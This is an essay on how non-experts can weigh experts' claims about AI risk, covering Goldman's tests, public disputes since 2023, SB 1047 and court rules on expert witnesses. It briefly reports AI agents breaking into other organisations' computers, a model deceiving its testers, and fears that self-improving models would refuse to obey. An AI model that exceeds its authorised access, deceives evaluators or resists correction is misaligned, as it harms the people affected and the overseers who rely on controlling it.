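A layperson who can't check the experts' technical statements can still apply Goldman's test of how well each side deals with counter-arguments. But Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence, because anybody may later be able to check a statement that only an expert can make today. An astronomer can predict an eclipse over Santa Fe for a certain day in 2130, and people there will be able to see whether she was right. Few people have such a record on AI, and nobody has one on whether it will cause a catastrophe.

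Credentials are a form of agreement. The people who award a degree do so because the student has mastered what they consider the field's basic methods and facts. If the whole field is mistaken, the degree may show only that its holder has learned the same mistake.

Counting how many experts agree can be badly misleading. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's own word, even if he is usually right. To show why, he works out the likelihood ratio for two experts, X and Y, who both assert a claim:

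ratio for both = ratio for X × [P(Y agrees | X asserts it and it is true) ÷ P(Y agrees | X asserts it and it is false)]

If Y always repeats what X says, both probabilities in the brackets are 1, so they cancel out and only X's ratio remains. The same happens if Y is 80 per cent likely to agree with X whether X is right or wrong. Y's agreement adds evidence only if he is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

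Suppose two disinterested non-builders, each with a ratio of 3, tell the regulator that the system is safe. If they reached their opinions separately, their ratios multiply to 9 and she should raise her estimate from 20 to 69 per cent, as she would for the disinterested builder. If one is only repeating the other, she should raise it only to 43 per cent. Most real cases fall in between. If the second person would agree 80 per cent of the time when the first was right and 60 per cent when the first was wrong, the combined ratio is 4 and her estimate should rise to 50 per cent.

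John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people are entitled to assume experts are independent until they find evidence to the contrary. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in the same field are very often influenced by the same third person, even if they have never influenced each other. The AI debate supports his view. Ten engineers at one company may all be reassured by the same internal test, and ten people who fear AI may all have got the idea from Bostrom's book. In either case, the agreement of all ten may be little stronger as evidence than the opinion of one.

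Agreement between people who share a source can still count as evidence, however. Goldman allows that Y adds weight if he has listened to X's reasons, looked for faults that X had not considered, and found that the reasons still hold. A listener could therefore ask each of the ten engineers what would have made him reject the internal test, and whether he has ever rejected one like it. She could also ask the ten worried people which of Bostrom's arguments they think are wrong, since anyone who can't name one may just be repeating him.

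The number of experts on each side also doesn't measure how good they are. Goldman would not tell a layperson to believe creationists over evolutionary biologists just because creationists were more numerous, since he thinks they rely more heavily on their leaders' opinions. He ends his paper neither optimistic nor pessimistic about laypeople's ability to judge experts. A later reply, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that laypeople have little hope of settling a technical question themselves, but is less optimistic than Goldman that judging the experts instead will give them better-justified beliefs.

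### Hinton and Bengio against LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio think AI could pose an existential risk, and Yann LeCun does not. All three helped invent the methods behind today's systems, so having experience building AI doesn't settle who is right.

*The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, a forum post, begins with a friend of the writer who had changed his mind about AI risk largely because of what Hinton said in May 2023. The writer thought the friend had changed his mind too much. He credited the three pioneers with 30 to 40 years in the field and with persisting with neural networks when most researchers had given up on them. But he counted only one big paper by any of them in the previous five years, and thought they knew less about the details of the newest models than the people building them. If "build AI models" is read in its strictest sense, the objection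 would count against all three.

The post also argued that the pioneers were right about neural networks partly for the wrong reason. They were drawn to the networks' resemblance to the brain, but the networks' success probably has more to do with how they represent information mathematically. A commenter replied that the brain's abilities were a good reason to imitate it. That seems fair, but the pioneers' excellent choice of research method in the 1980s is weak evidence that they can predict what companies and governments will do with AI in the 2030s.

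LeCun worked in Hinton's research group after his doctorate, and Bengio later worked with LeCun at Bell Labs on a system for reading handwritten cheques. The three know much the same science, so their disagreement probably doesn't come from differences in technical experience. They may have different views on how much future systems will differ from present ones, or on how well people will respond to warning signs.

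Goldman's five kinds of evidence help only a little here. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the Turing Award, so it gives no reason to trust one over the others. Hinton also won a Nobel Prize in 2024, but for work on neural networks, not forecasting. Both Hinton and LeCun have made wrong predictions, Hinton about radiologists and LeCun about what language models could learn from text.

Their interests differ more. Hinton left Google in 2023 and said that he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. His warning appears to go against his own interest because it casts doubt on his life's work, although it has also made him far more famous. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that is developing an alternative to large language models. He now has a commercial reason to call language models a dead end, but he was saying so long before he had the company. Bengio began to warn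 the public two years before he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI and relies on donations, in 2025. None of the three seems to have adopted his opinion to suit his present position.

The two-to-one split is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Hinton and Bengio may not have judged independently. They have been colleagues for decades, became publicly alarmed in the same few months, and had seen the same new chatbots and probably read the same arguments. Suppose a legislator starts with a 20 per cent chance that AI poses an existential risk and gives each man's judgement a likelihood ratio of 3. If all three judged independently, the two warnings and one denial would combine to a ratio of 3 and raise her estimate to 43 per cent. If Bengio's agreement with Hinton adds only as much as the second non-builder's did in the earlier example, the combined ratio is about 1.3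 and her estimate rises to 25 per cent.

The legislator would learn more from Hinton's and LeCun's reasons. According to the forum post's writer, Hinton has said that he became worried while working on a more brain-like way for computers to learn. He concluded that backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, was going to be better than anything modelled on the brain. This evidence came from his research, and he can explain it. LeCun knows backpropagation equally well, so the legislator can ask him whether Hinton is right about it. If he says yes, she can ask both men why a better way of learning would, or would not, lead to machines that people cannot control. Much of the answer will be about what goals such machines would have and who would be in charge of them, and experience building neural networks gives neither man much advantage on those questions.

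## Public disputes since 2023, judged step by step

Hinton and LeCun can discuss backpropagation as equals, but most public disputes about AI risk are between people with very different careers, and someone eventually brings up the difference. In five well-known disputes since 2023, one side dismissed the other for having no experience or the wrong kind, and some of these dismissals were fair.

### LeCun against Yudkowsky

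In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. Yudkowsky thought this was far too weak and argued in *Time* that governments should shut down all large training runs. LeCun opposed any pause. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, he and Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, discuss their doubts about the proposal, and LeCun explains why he does not expect language models to reach human-level intelligence.

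That April, LeCun and Yudkowsky argued directly on Twitter. LeCun wrote that intelligent machines would try to dominate people only if someone designed them to, and that "we will obviously design them to not do so." He thought the law could restrain them much as it restrains companies. He added that debating the safety of such a machine before anyone had a half-credible design for one was like debating the sex of angels. He also told Yudkowsky, who never went to university, that scientists learn not to fool themselves by "getting your research past your advisor and getting your publications to survive peer review".

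The remark about peer review was a poor answer to Yudkowsky, because he had given reasons. He doubted, for example, that all of Meta's employees together were more brilliant in every respect than the mathematician John von Neumann. If combining many people does not produce a much better mind than one person's, the laws that restrain companies may do little to restrain a machine with such a mind. Anyone can think of evidence on both sides. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of thousands who voted on each move, with strong players advising them. But thousands of people can build an airliner, which no genius could do alone. A doctorate in machine learning is little help in deciding which example is the better guide.

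LeCun's point about the missing design is an argument that would be just as good from someone without a doctorate. One reply is that people may have little time between seeing the design and running the machine. Experience matters more to his claim that engineers will "obviously" build machines that don't seek power, because builders know how often models turn out as intended. Three years later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which nobody had designed them to do. "Obviously" was too strong, though LeCun could answer that those agents ran on language models, which he does not expect to become superhuman.

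The argument also became personal, with accusations that had nothing to do with whether people could control a superhuman machine. LeCun accused Yudkowsky of scaring teenagers. Yudkowsky replied that LeCun was a senior employee of Facebook, which had contributed to many cases of teenage depression, though he conceded that this could not justify his own conduct.

LeCun would have had a stronger case if he had questioned only Yudkowsky's confidence. Yudkowsky treats disaster as close to certain, and nobody has had the feedback that would make such a judgement reliable. LeCun's confidence that things will be fine is equally unreliable for the same reason.

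According to Tech Newsday's *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023), LeCun in October 2023 accused Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, of "fear-mongering" and "massive corporate lobbying" for rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI. He may have been right about the lobbying, although his employer gave its models away and stood to lose from such rules. But he had said that spring that the people who fear AGI are rarely the ones who build AI, and these three run companies that build it. Together, his two claims would let him dismiss almost anyone who says they fear AI, outsiders because they have never built it and company heads because they are only pretending for profit.

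LeCun's advice in May 2026 was more careful. "Don't listen to CEOs," he told Axios, arguing that they have a vested interest in making their products seem powerful. Capacity's *'Don't listen to CEOs'* (2026) explains that he was mainly attacking forecasts about jobs. Amodei had estimated that AI could affect up to half of entry-level jobs in fields such as law and finance within one to five years. The month before, LeCun had written that Amodei knew nothing about how technological revolutions affect the labour market, and added, "Don't listen to him, Sam, Yoshua, Geoff, or me on this topic."

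This objection is fair. Amodei was asking people to trust his forecast, the question belongs largely to economics, and LeCun disqualified himself on the same grounds. Capacity rather missed the point by recommending LeCun's view as "grounded in four decades of actual research", since LeCun had just said that this research did not qualify him. The article's employment figures are more useful than anyone's reputation. American unemployment was 4.3 per cent in March 2026, but in jobs exposed to AI, the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 found work had fallen by about 14 per cent. These figures show no general collapse in employment, though they can't refute a forecast that still has years to run.

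LeCun also told Axios that AI tools are "still not very good at reasoning". His own advice about vested interests applies to this claim, because his company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion to develop an alternative to language models. Listeners can also test the claim themselves with a current model.

### California's SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. In its later form, the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan and to be able to shut a model down. The state's attorney general could have sued them if a model caused a catastrophe.

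The people who build AI disagreed about the bill, so a legislator who wanted to side with them could have voted either way. Hinton and Bengio supported it. LeCun and Ng opposed it, as did Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose collection of labelled images, ImageNet, helped start the boom in neural networks. OpenAI also opposed it, while Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

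In August Nancy Pelosi, a former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". She isn't an engineer either, and relied on experts, Li in particular. Anyone who calls a bill ill informed should be able to point to a mistake in its text.

Li tried to do so that month in an article for Fortune. She wrote that the bill would force developers to put a "kill switch" in every large model, and that programmers would then hesitate to build on free models that someone might switch off. But legislators had already amended the bill to limit the shutdown requirement to copies the developer controlled, so a company that gave its model away would have had no duty to switch off other people's copies. Li knows far more about AI than almost any lawyer, but a lawyer who had read the definition of "full shutdown" would have been a better guide on this point.

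The draft bill made it perjury to lie to the state in a sworn statement about safety. Some opponents in the start-up world warned that developers could go to prison for failing to foresee how people would misuse a model, which the perjury provision did not cover. The legislature later removed the provision.

Anthropic's criticisms are an example of how experience can improve a bill. In July the company objected to letting a new state agency dictate safety practices before any harm had occurred, because nobody yet knew which practices worked best. It proposed judging developers mainly by whether their own precautions were reasonable. In August the legislature dropped the agency and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care". People who had tested frontier models had good reason to doubt that anyone could give that assurance, and they could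 explain why to legislators who had never tested one.

In September more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies urged the governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign the bill. They warned that the most powerful models might soon help people make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. After Hinton endorsed their letter, LeCun wrote that many of the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do. He attributed this to their "inexperience" and thought they wildly overestimated their employers' lead.

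The letter was short and drew much of its force from the signatories' jobs, so it was fair to ask about their experience. But many of them had worked on frontier models more recently than most of the bill's opponents, and LeCun offered no evidence that they were inexperienced. Overrating one's employer is a bias that people with years of experience can have too. His objection has looked weaker since 2026, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers. The models did not attack critical infrastructure, but the employees had been right to expect that models would soon be capable of serious intrusions.

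Both sides also had financial interests. Li had recently co-founded the company World Labs with money from Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that campaigned against the bill. Dan Hendrycks, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, had a stake in a company that sold AI safety tools. He gave up the stake after critics complained. These interests were a reason to check what each of them said about the bill, which was easy because the bill was public.

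Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued that it singled out models by their size and cost, when a smaller model that made critical decisions could be just as dangerous. That argument is about what a law should cover, and engineers can answer only part of that question. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

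Pelosi's phrase fairly described parts of the early draft, but she used it in August, after legislators had corrected some of the worst parts and shortly before they corrected more. By then, several of the opponents' claims were less well informed than the bill.

### Matt Shumer's essay

In February 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs HyperWrite, a small company that sells AI writing tools, published an essay called *Something Big Is Happening*, which spread quickly online. Techdirt's *If You're Going To Defend AI And Whine About Its Critics* quotes him as writing, "I am no longer needed for the actual technical work of my job." He said he could describe a piece of software in plain English, leave his computer for four hours, and return to find it finished, with nothing to correct. He expected the same to happen soon in other professions. He thought many people doubted this because they had tried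 only free or outdated tools.

This challenge to the sceptics' testimony about what AI can do is partly fair, because claims about current models need results from current models. Someone who tried a free chatbot in 2024 and got bad code has learned nothing about the best model of February 2026. Karpathy made a similar complaint two months after Shumer, but he also explained why progress in programming might not carry over to other work.

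Shumer's evidence about other professions was much weaker. He had used AI to write software, and an accountant who has used the same model on real accounts knows more than he does about whether it can replace accountants. Even his report on his own work needs checking, since the programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. METR's second trial, reported in the same month as Shumer's essay, suggests that AI was probably speeding up experienced programmers by then. That supports him on the direction of change, but it is far from showing that those programmers were no longer needed.

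Shumer's record is another reason for caution. In September 2024 he announced Reflection 70B, which he claimed was the best open model in the world. Outside testers could not reproduce its scores, and he apologised for getting ahead of himself.

Techdirt attacked the essay on two grounds. The first was that Shumer sells automation software, so he gains if people believe him. This objection is fair, because he was asking readers to trust his account of work they had not seen. The second was that he ignored the harm AI does, including pollution from data centres and the use of AI against unions, and that anyone who leaves this out is "in marketing". That may be true, but a model can write excellent code even if its data centre pollutes, so a list of harms doesn't help a reader judge whether the tools had improved.

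Some readers who commented on the article made better use of experience. One had spent days trying to get AI to write usable code in VBA, a language for automating Microsoft Office, and asked which product Shumer had used. Everyone should have asked this, though the reader didn't name his own product either. Another, a programmer, wrote that the hard part of programming is deciding exactly what to build, and that firms selling cheap outsourced work had made the same promises twenty years earlier. Shumer could answer by showing what he asked for, what he got, and whether customers were happy with it.

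A third reader distrusted anyone who answers an argument by saying that things have changed since it began. Glyph objects to being told to try a newer model for the same reason. Shumer and a sceptic could address this objection by agreeing on a task and a model in advance. If the model failed, Shumer would have to accept the result instead of pointing to next month's release.

### "Get off my lawn"

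Yudkowsky, for his part, objects to his critics as newcomers to the debate. In the autumn of 2025, the New York Times journalist Ezra Klein interviewed him about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with his colleague Nate Soares. Klein mentioned critics who think AI progress is stalling well short of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Yudkowsky replied, "I had to tell these Johnny-come-lately kids to get off my lawn."

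One of those critics was Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University who writes about technology. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, he took the remark to mean that only the original believers may join the discussion. If Yudkowsky meant that, he broke the freedom rule, under which neither side may stop the other from expressing doubt.

One reader, a self-described safety researcher who doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence, thought Newport had misunderstood Yudkowsky. In his view, Yudkowsky was talking about people who have only recently heard of AI, think language models are the only kind, and conclude that if language models cannot become superintelligent, no AI can. People who have followed the field for longer know that researchers have changed methods before and expect them to do so again.

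If the reader is right, Yudkowsky's long experience does provide evidence that he could have given Klein in a sentence. Neural networks were unfashionable for years before they displaced older methods in the 2010s, as anyone can check in a history of the field. Newport could accept this and still doubt that the next method will arrive soon. But "Johnny-come-lately" is a strange name for Newport, who has a doctorate in computer science and certainly knew about AI before ChatGPT. So Yudkowsky's underlying argument was reasonable, but his objection was unfair to Newport, the critic Klein had asked about.

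Anyone who claims seniority also invites questions about his record. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* points out that in 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and, by default, to wipe out humanity. People should not hold a prediction from that age against him forever, but someone who wants credit for a quarter of a century in the debate has to accept being judged on the early years too.

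Newport asked why Yudkowsky never explained how anyone would build superintelligence. He compared this to a speaker at a bioethics conference who spends an hour on fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus without explaining how anybody could clone one. It is a good question, and asking it takes no technical experience. The safety researcher had a good answer. If tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning a Tyrannosaurus, and even the sceptics among them thought it might take only 15 years, a conference would be wise to discuss fences. He added that several prominent sceptics of language models, including LeCun, think superintelligence is plausible within 20 years.

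Newport also relied on experience himself. He wrote that "people with engineering experience" can study the latest developments and make reasonable predictions about the near future. One of his examples was his view that the best coding models struggled to produce anything more advanced than basic demonstrations, but by April 2026 Karpathy was describing programmers who watched a model restructure a whole codebase in an hour. This shows how quickly an expert's account of what AI can't do may go out of date, though it doesn't show that superintelligence is near.

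### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He wrote that people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of ..." and that neither company was acting responsibly. Two days later, Forlini (2026), who covers AI for Fortune, reported that the post had over 150 million views.

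Coxon had joined Anthropic earlier that year because of its reputation for safety. According to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek report on his interview with the Wall Street Journal, he found the company's safety work sincere. But he had concluded that no company could responsibly develop AI that outperforms people at most tasks unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down together.

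His posts and interviews contained several claims, and his job helped him with some much more than others.

| What Coxon claimed | Evidence it needs | How well his job placed him |
|---|---|---|
| People building AI fear that it could kill everyone | What staff say in private, ideally from an anonymous survey | Very well, after three years among them at two companies |
| OpenAI and Anthropic are acting irresponsibly | Records of what each company knew and decided | Well for what he saw, but a pretraining researcher does not see everything |
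| AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Arguments about what future systems will want and whether people could stop them | Slightly better than other people who know the arguments |
| A slowdown would work only if it included China | Knowledge of Chinese companies and of past agreements between rival powers | Hardly at all |

Other insiders quickly supported his account of what staff believe. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who had given the estimate of more than 10 per cent, and Samuel Marks, who also leads safety research at Anthropic. Marks wrote that, in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Isaac and Conger's *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution* describes messages from an Anthropic group chat that the New York Times had seen, in which one employee wrote,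 "It's what we've all been saying." Researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Google reacted similarly.

This is good evidence that many insiders are afraid, but it doesn't show how many. Worried employees are more likely to join such a chat and to post in support of someone who resigns in alarm. Coxon himself wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake. Marks's remark about seniority is worth testing, since senior staff see more inside information but also often own more shares.

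The best-known dismissal came from Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face. The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026) reports that he compared asking Coxon about extinction to asking an air-conditioning technician about climate change. The comparison works against Coxon's forecast but not against his report of what his colleagues believe. A technician knows how the machine works, but climate scientists study what millions of machines do to the atmosphere. Likewise, a pretraining researcher has no special knowledge of how AI might end civilisation. But if the technician reported that everyone in his trade was quietly frightened of the gas in the pipes, it would be foolish to dismiss him for not being a climate scientist.

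Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed the fears as "made up". Tom's Hardware's *AI leaders clash over safety fears* points out that Nvidia profits enormously from AI's growth and would lose from a slowdown. Huang gave no reasons in the published accounts, so his financial interest matters a great deal. He knows far more about chips than Coxon does, but that doesn't help him know what Anthropic's researchers believe.

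Nvidia had also just agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $13 billion, so Huang's and Delangue's opinions were not entirely independent. That is a reason to count their two dismissals as little more than one. People who suspect that industry money fed the backlash can cite the purchase, but it is not evidence that anybody paid for the dismissals or planned them together. Delangue's position was also more complicated, because his company had been the victim of OpenAI's agents in July and he later offered to help with the safety measures that Amodei proposed.

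Other critics suspected that Coxon's side was promoting something. Dagens PS's *Anthropic-chefen*, a Swedish report that draws on the BBC, says that the computer scientist Wendy Hall was shocked by the posts but thought they might partly be publicity, because OpenAI and Anthropic were about to sell shares to the public. The Daily Wire (2026), a conservative site, called Coxon's many interviews a "pitch" for government regulation.

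Hall's suspicion is reasonable in general but fits this case badly. Coxon had left, and he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger still worked for Anthropic, but he wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Dagens PS thought this hard to dismiss as marketing, because the man whose job was to solve the problem was admitting that nobody had solved it. Frightened staff and a publicity department may still both have benefited from the same posts.

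Shyam Sankar of Palantir blamed effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long taken extinction risks seriously. According to the Free Press Journal, he argued that its followers want to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans. He cited Sam Bankman-Fried as a warning. Bankman-Fried promised to spend his cryptocurrency fortune on protecting humanity and went to prison for stealing billions of dollars from customers.

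Bankman-Fried's crimes have no bearing on whether people could control a superhuman AI. Sankar has a better point if many of the people who warn about AI learned to fear it from the same movement, because their agreement is then weaker evidence than if they had reached their views independently. To use that point against Coxon, Sankar would have to show that Coxon got his fear from the movement. Even then, Coxon's reasons would need an answer, and they can be judged without knowing where he got them. Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that competing companies inevitably compromise on safety, and that he feared models able to improve themselves would end up refusing to obey.

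Donald Trump called the warnings a hoax. He told a technology conference over Huang's phone that the robots would not be taking over.

Tom's Hardware made the fairest criticism of Coxon, that he had released no documents or data and had not explained how AI would kill everyone. In CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026), he said events were starting to resemble a science-fiction film, but that comparison doesn't explain how AI would kill people. Other colleagues can confirm or deny his account of what colleagues say, so he doesn't need secret documents to support it. His claim that the companies behave irresponsibly does need evidence, and a reader who has only his word for it should be less sure than he is.

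Forlini complained that the man who gave the warning had not told people what to do. Within days, the man was calling for governments to cooperate on a slowdown. Even if he had proposed nothing, the complaint would not have counted against his warning, because someone can recognize a danger without knowing how to fix it.

Bilal Chughtai, who worked on safety at Google DeepMind, resigned soon after Coxon left and warned that humanity might be running out of time. Around the same time, Josh Engels said he had left Google DeepMind for METR three weeks earlier because he saw a serious risk that current systems are not aligned enough to improve themselves safely. Engels's claim is narrower than Coxon's and closer to his own work, so listeners have more reason to defer to him on it. Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Altman told his staff that OpenAI was willing to do so if its rivals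 did too. Embedded evaluators could eventually check what Coxon said about the companies' conduct, but OpenAI's first pilots don't cover whether the company keeps its own safety promises.

### Errors that recur

In several of these disputes, critics demanded different experience depending on whom they wanted to dismiss. In 2023 LeCun discounted people who feared AGI because they rarely built AI. When employees of AI companies supported SB 1047, he thought they had too little experience to see how hard the next steps would be. When a man who had trained models at two leading companies said he was afraid, Delangue compared him to a technician. A listener can test such a demand by asking the critic to name someone he considers qualified who disagrees with him. If he can't, he is probably objecting to the opinion rather than the lack of experience.

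Sympathetic listeners made the opposite mistake. They trusted a speaker's forecast because they believed the speaker's report about a different subject, one the speaker knew well. Shumer knew how his own software got written, but not what would happen to lawyers. Coxon knew what his colleagues feared, but those fears could still be mistaken.

People also answered claims that their opponents had not made. Li criticised a kill switch requirement, but the amended bill did not apply it to models a company had given away. Techdirt responded to an essay about what AI can do by listing the harm it does. Newport may have done the same with the remark about the lawn. Each could have avoided this by checking the original words, which were public.

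Nearly everyone noticed the other side's financial interests before their own. Techdirt was right that Shumer had a financial interest, and Tom's Hardware was right that Huang did, but such an interest is only a reason to examine someone's claims more closely. LeCun did best on this point when he included himself among the people to ignore about jobs.

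## How courts decide whether experience qualifies a witness

When one side in an American federal court challenges an expert witness's experience, a judge rules on whether the challenge is fair, often before the witness testifies to the jury. Since 2025, several of these rulings have concerned experts on AI. LeCun, Yudkowsky and Delangue could each dismiss an opponent's experience without anyone making such a ruling.

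### Rule 702, step by step

Ordinary witnesses mostly describe what they saw and heard. An expert witness may also offer opinions based on specialised knowledge, under conditions set by Federal Rule of Evidence 702. govinfo's *Rules of Evidence*, the US government's official text, includes the rule with notes by the advisory committee that drafted it.

The first condition is that the witness is qualified by "knowledge, skill, experience, training, or education". Any one of the five is enough. The committee had physicians and architects in mind, but also bankers and landowners who can say what land is worth. An engineer who learned everything on the job can therefore qualify without a degree, and a professor can qualify by study without having built a product.

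Qualifying is only the start. The side that calls the witness must also show that four further things are more likely than not:

1. The witness's specialised knowledge will help the jury, or the judge if there is no jury, to understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact.
2. The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
3. It comes from reliable principles and methods.
4. The opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

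Suppose a bank sues the supplier of an AI system that approved fraudulent loans. The bank calls an engineer who has deployed such systems for ten years to testify that the supplier barely tested this one. His experience probably qualifies him, and he can help jurors who could not read a test log themselves. But he must also have studied the supplier's logs, not just three screenshots from the bank's lawyer. He must have judged the testing by a method other engineers would recognise, without skipping a check that might have favoured the supplier. If he fails on any of these points, the judge should exclude his opinion, however experienced he is.

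Walton's critical questions cover much of what the rule requires, but a judge can enforce the rule. The committee amended it in 2023 because many courts had been too lenient. They had let juries decide whether an expert had a sufficient basis for an opinion, which the committee called an incorrect application of the rule. The committee also stressed that an expert's opinion must not go further than the method can support. For example, forensic experts should not claim absolute certainty if their method is subjective.

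### Daubert, Joiner and Kumho Tire

Three Supreme Court decisions set out most of what judges look for. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Court made trial judges responsible for keeping out unreliable expert testimony. It suggested asking whether the expert's theory or technique can be or has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, how often it produces errors, whether standards control its use, and whether scientists generally accept it. Judges don't have to consider every factor, and some factors fit certain fields badly.

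In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician blamed his lung cancer on chemicals he had handled at work. His experts relied partly on studies of infant mice that had received enormous doses. The Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion when there is "too great an analytical gap" between it and the data. Many public claims about AI have a similar gap. Someone might conclude that a later model will seize power because a current one deceived its testers in an artificial exercise, or that the next chatbot will be safe because millions of people have used an existing one safely. Either conclusion may be right, but an expert would have to explain how it follows from the evidence.

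*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) is the most useful of the three for judging builders. A minivan's tyre had blown out, killing a passenger, and the family's expert blamed a defect. He had a master's degree in mechanical engineering and had worked for Michelin for ten years. The trial judge did not doubt his qualifications but excluded his opinion because he had not shown that his way of inspecting a tyre by sight and touch could reliably reveal why this one had failed. The Supreme Court agreed and held that judges must examine technical and practical expertise as well as science.

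The Court did not require every expert to work like a scientist. It gave the example of a perfume tester who can distinguish 140 odours at a sniff. Nobody expects him to publish his method, but a judge might still ask whether other perfume testers would accept the way he prepares.

### What a witness must explain about experience

The committee accepts that experience alone can be enough, and notes that in some fields most reliable expert testimony rests on little else. But a judge must do more than take "the expert's word for it", so a witness who relies mainly on experience has to explain how it leads to the conclusion, why it is a sufficient basis for the opinion, and how they have reliably applied it to the facts.

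The committee gives the example of a police officer who interprets code words in a recorded conversation between drug dealers. The officer relies on the principle that dealers regularly use code to hide what they are doing, and applies long experience of such conversations to this one. If both the principle and the method are reliable, the judge should let the officer testify. The committee also quotes an appeals court that thought it "exactly backwards" for engineers to escape scrutiny just by saying they had used no particular method.

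The engineer in the loan case could meet all three demands by saying that he had run 200 tests of this kind, that in 30 of them a fault appeared only after he varied the wording of the applications, and that the supplier had used a single wording throughout. He would meet none of them by saying only that ten years of experience had taught him to recognize a poor test.

The committee's demand is stricter than the requirement that people who appeal to experience name the evidence it gave them, because a witness must also connect that evidence to the case. A builder with tacit knowledge may therefore be unable to testify about a correct hunch because they cannot explain it. The committee adds that the more subjective and controversial an expert's inquiry is, the more likely it is that the judge should exclude the testimony. Estimates of the chance that AI will kill everyone are among the most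 subjective and controversial opinions an expert can give.

### Amphetamine users and a lung doctor

Two older cases mentioned in the committee's notes show what experience qualifies a witness to say. In *United States v. Westbrook* (1990), the appeals court approved testimony from two heavy amphetamine users that a substance was amphetamine. It held that the trial judge had been wrong to let a third witness say the same thing, because that witness had no experience of the drug.

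The two users testified as lay witnesses who knew the substance, and the committee discusses them in its notes on Rule 701, which covers lay opinions. The committee adds that a witness would have to qualify as an expert to describe how people manufacture a drug or how a distribution network operates. By the same reasoning, someone who uses a chatbot every day for legal research could tell a court what its invented citations usually look like, but would need other qualifications to explain how its training produces them.

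In *Moore v. Ashland Chemical* (1998), a doctor was ready to testify that exposure to chemicals at work had caused a man's breathing problems. The appeals court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude this opinion because the doctor had not grounded it sufficiently in scientific method. Doctors learn a great deal from treating patients about what is wrong with their lungs and what helps. But a patient's recovery does not confirm what made him ill, so a doctor can practise for decades and get little feedback about causes.

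*Moore* does not bar all doctors from testifying about causes. The committee also cites a case in which the appeals court thought an expert could leave some possible causes open if he had considered and reasonably ruled out the most obvious ones. The problem in *Moore* was the doctor's grounds for his opinion rather than his profession. Someone who has trained language models and wants to testify about how they will affect civilisation has the same problem, and could solve it by finding better grounds.

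### Stuart Russell in Musk v. OpenAI

In 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had to apply these rules to AI risk. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, had sued the company, its president Greg Brockman, Sam Altman and Microsoft, claiming they had betrayed OpenAI's charitable mission by pursuing profit. His lawyers hired Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, to testify about AI safety, and OpenAI asked the judge to exclude him.

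At a hearing on 13 March, OpenAI did not dispute Russell's academic credentials, but its lawyer argued that his opinions were simply his personal views, according to Local News Matters, a San Francisco Bay Area news site. The lawyer objected most strongly to an estimate that the risk of AGI threatening humanity's existence was 1 to 3 per cent a year over ten years. If the annual risk stayed constant, the risk over the decade would be about 10 to 26 per cent. The lawyer said that the estimate had no scientific basis and might make jurors fear for their own families.

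On 25 March, in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the judge ruled separately on each of Russell's four opinions.

| What Russell wanted to tell the jury | OpenAI's main objection | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a powerful and transformative technology | It has no bearing on the facts in dispute | Admitted |
| Without investment and progress in understanding and controlling AI, it carries substantial risks of misuse, malfunction and wider harm | The same | Admitted |
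| Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue AGI despite the safety risks | It rests on Russell's say-so and an anonymous news article | Admitted |
| If people do not adequately address the risks, they could become catastrophic | It is speculative and relies on other people's probabilities | Excluded |

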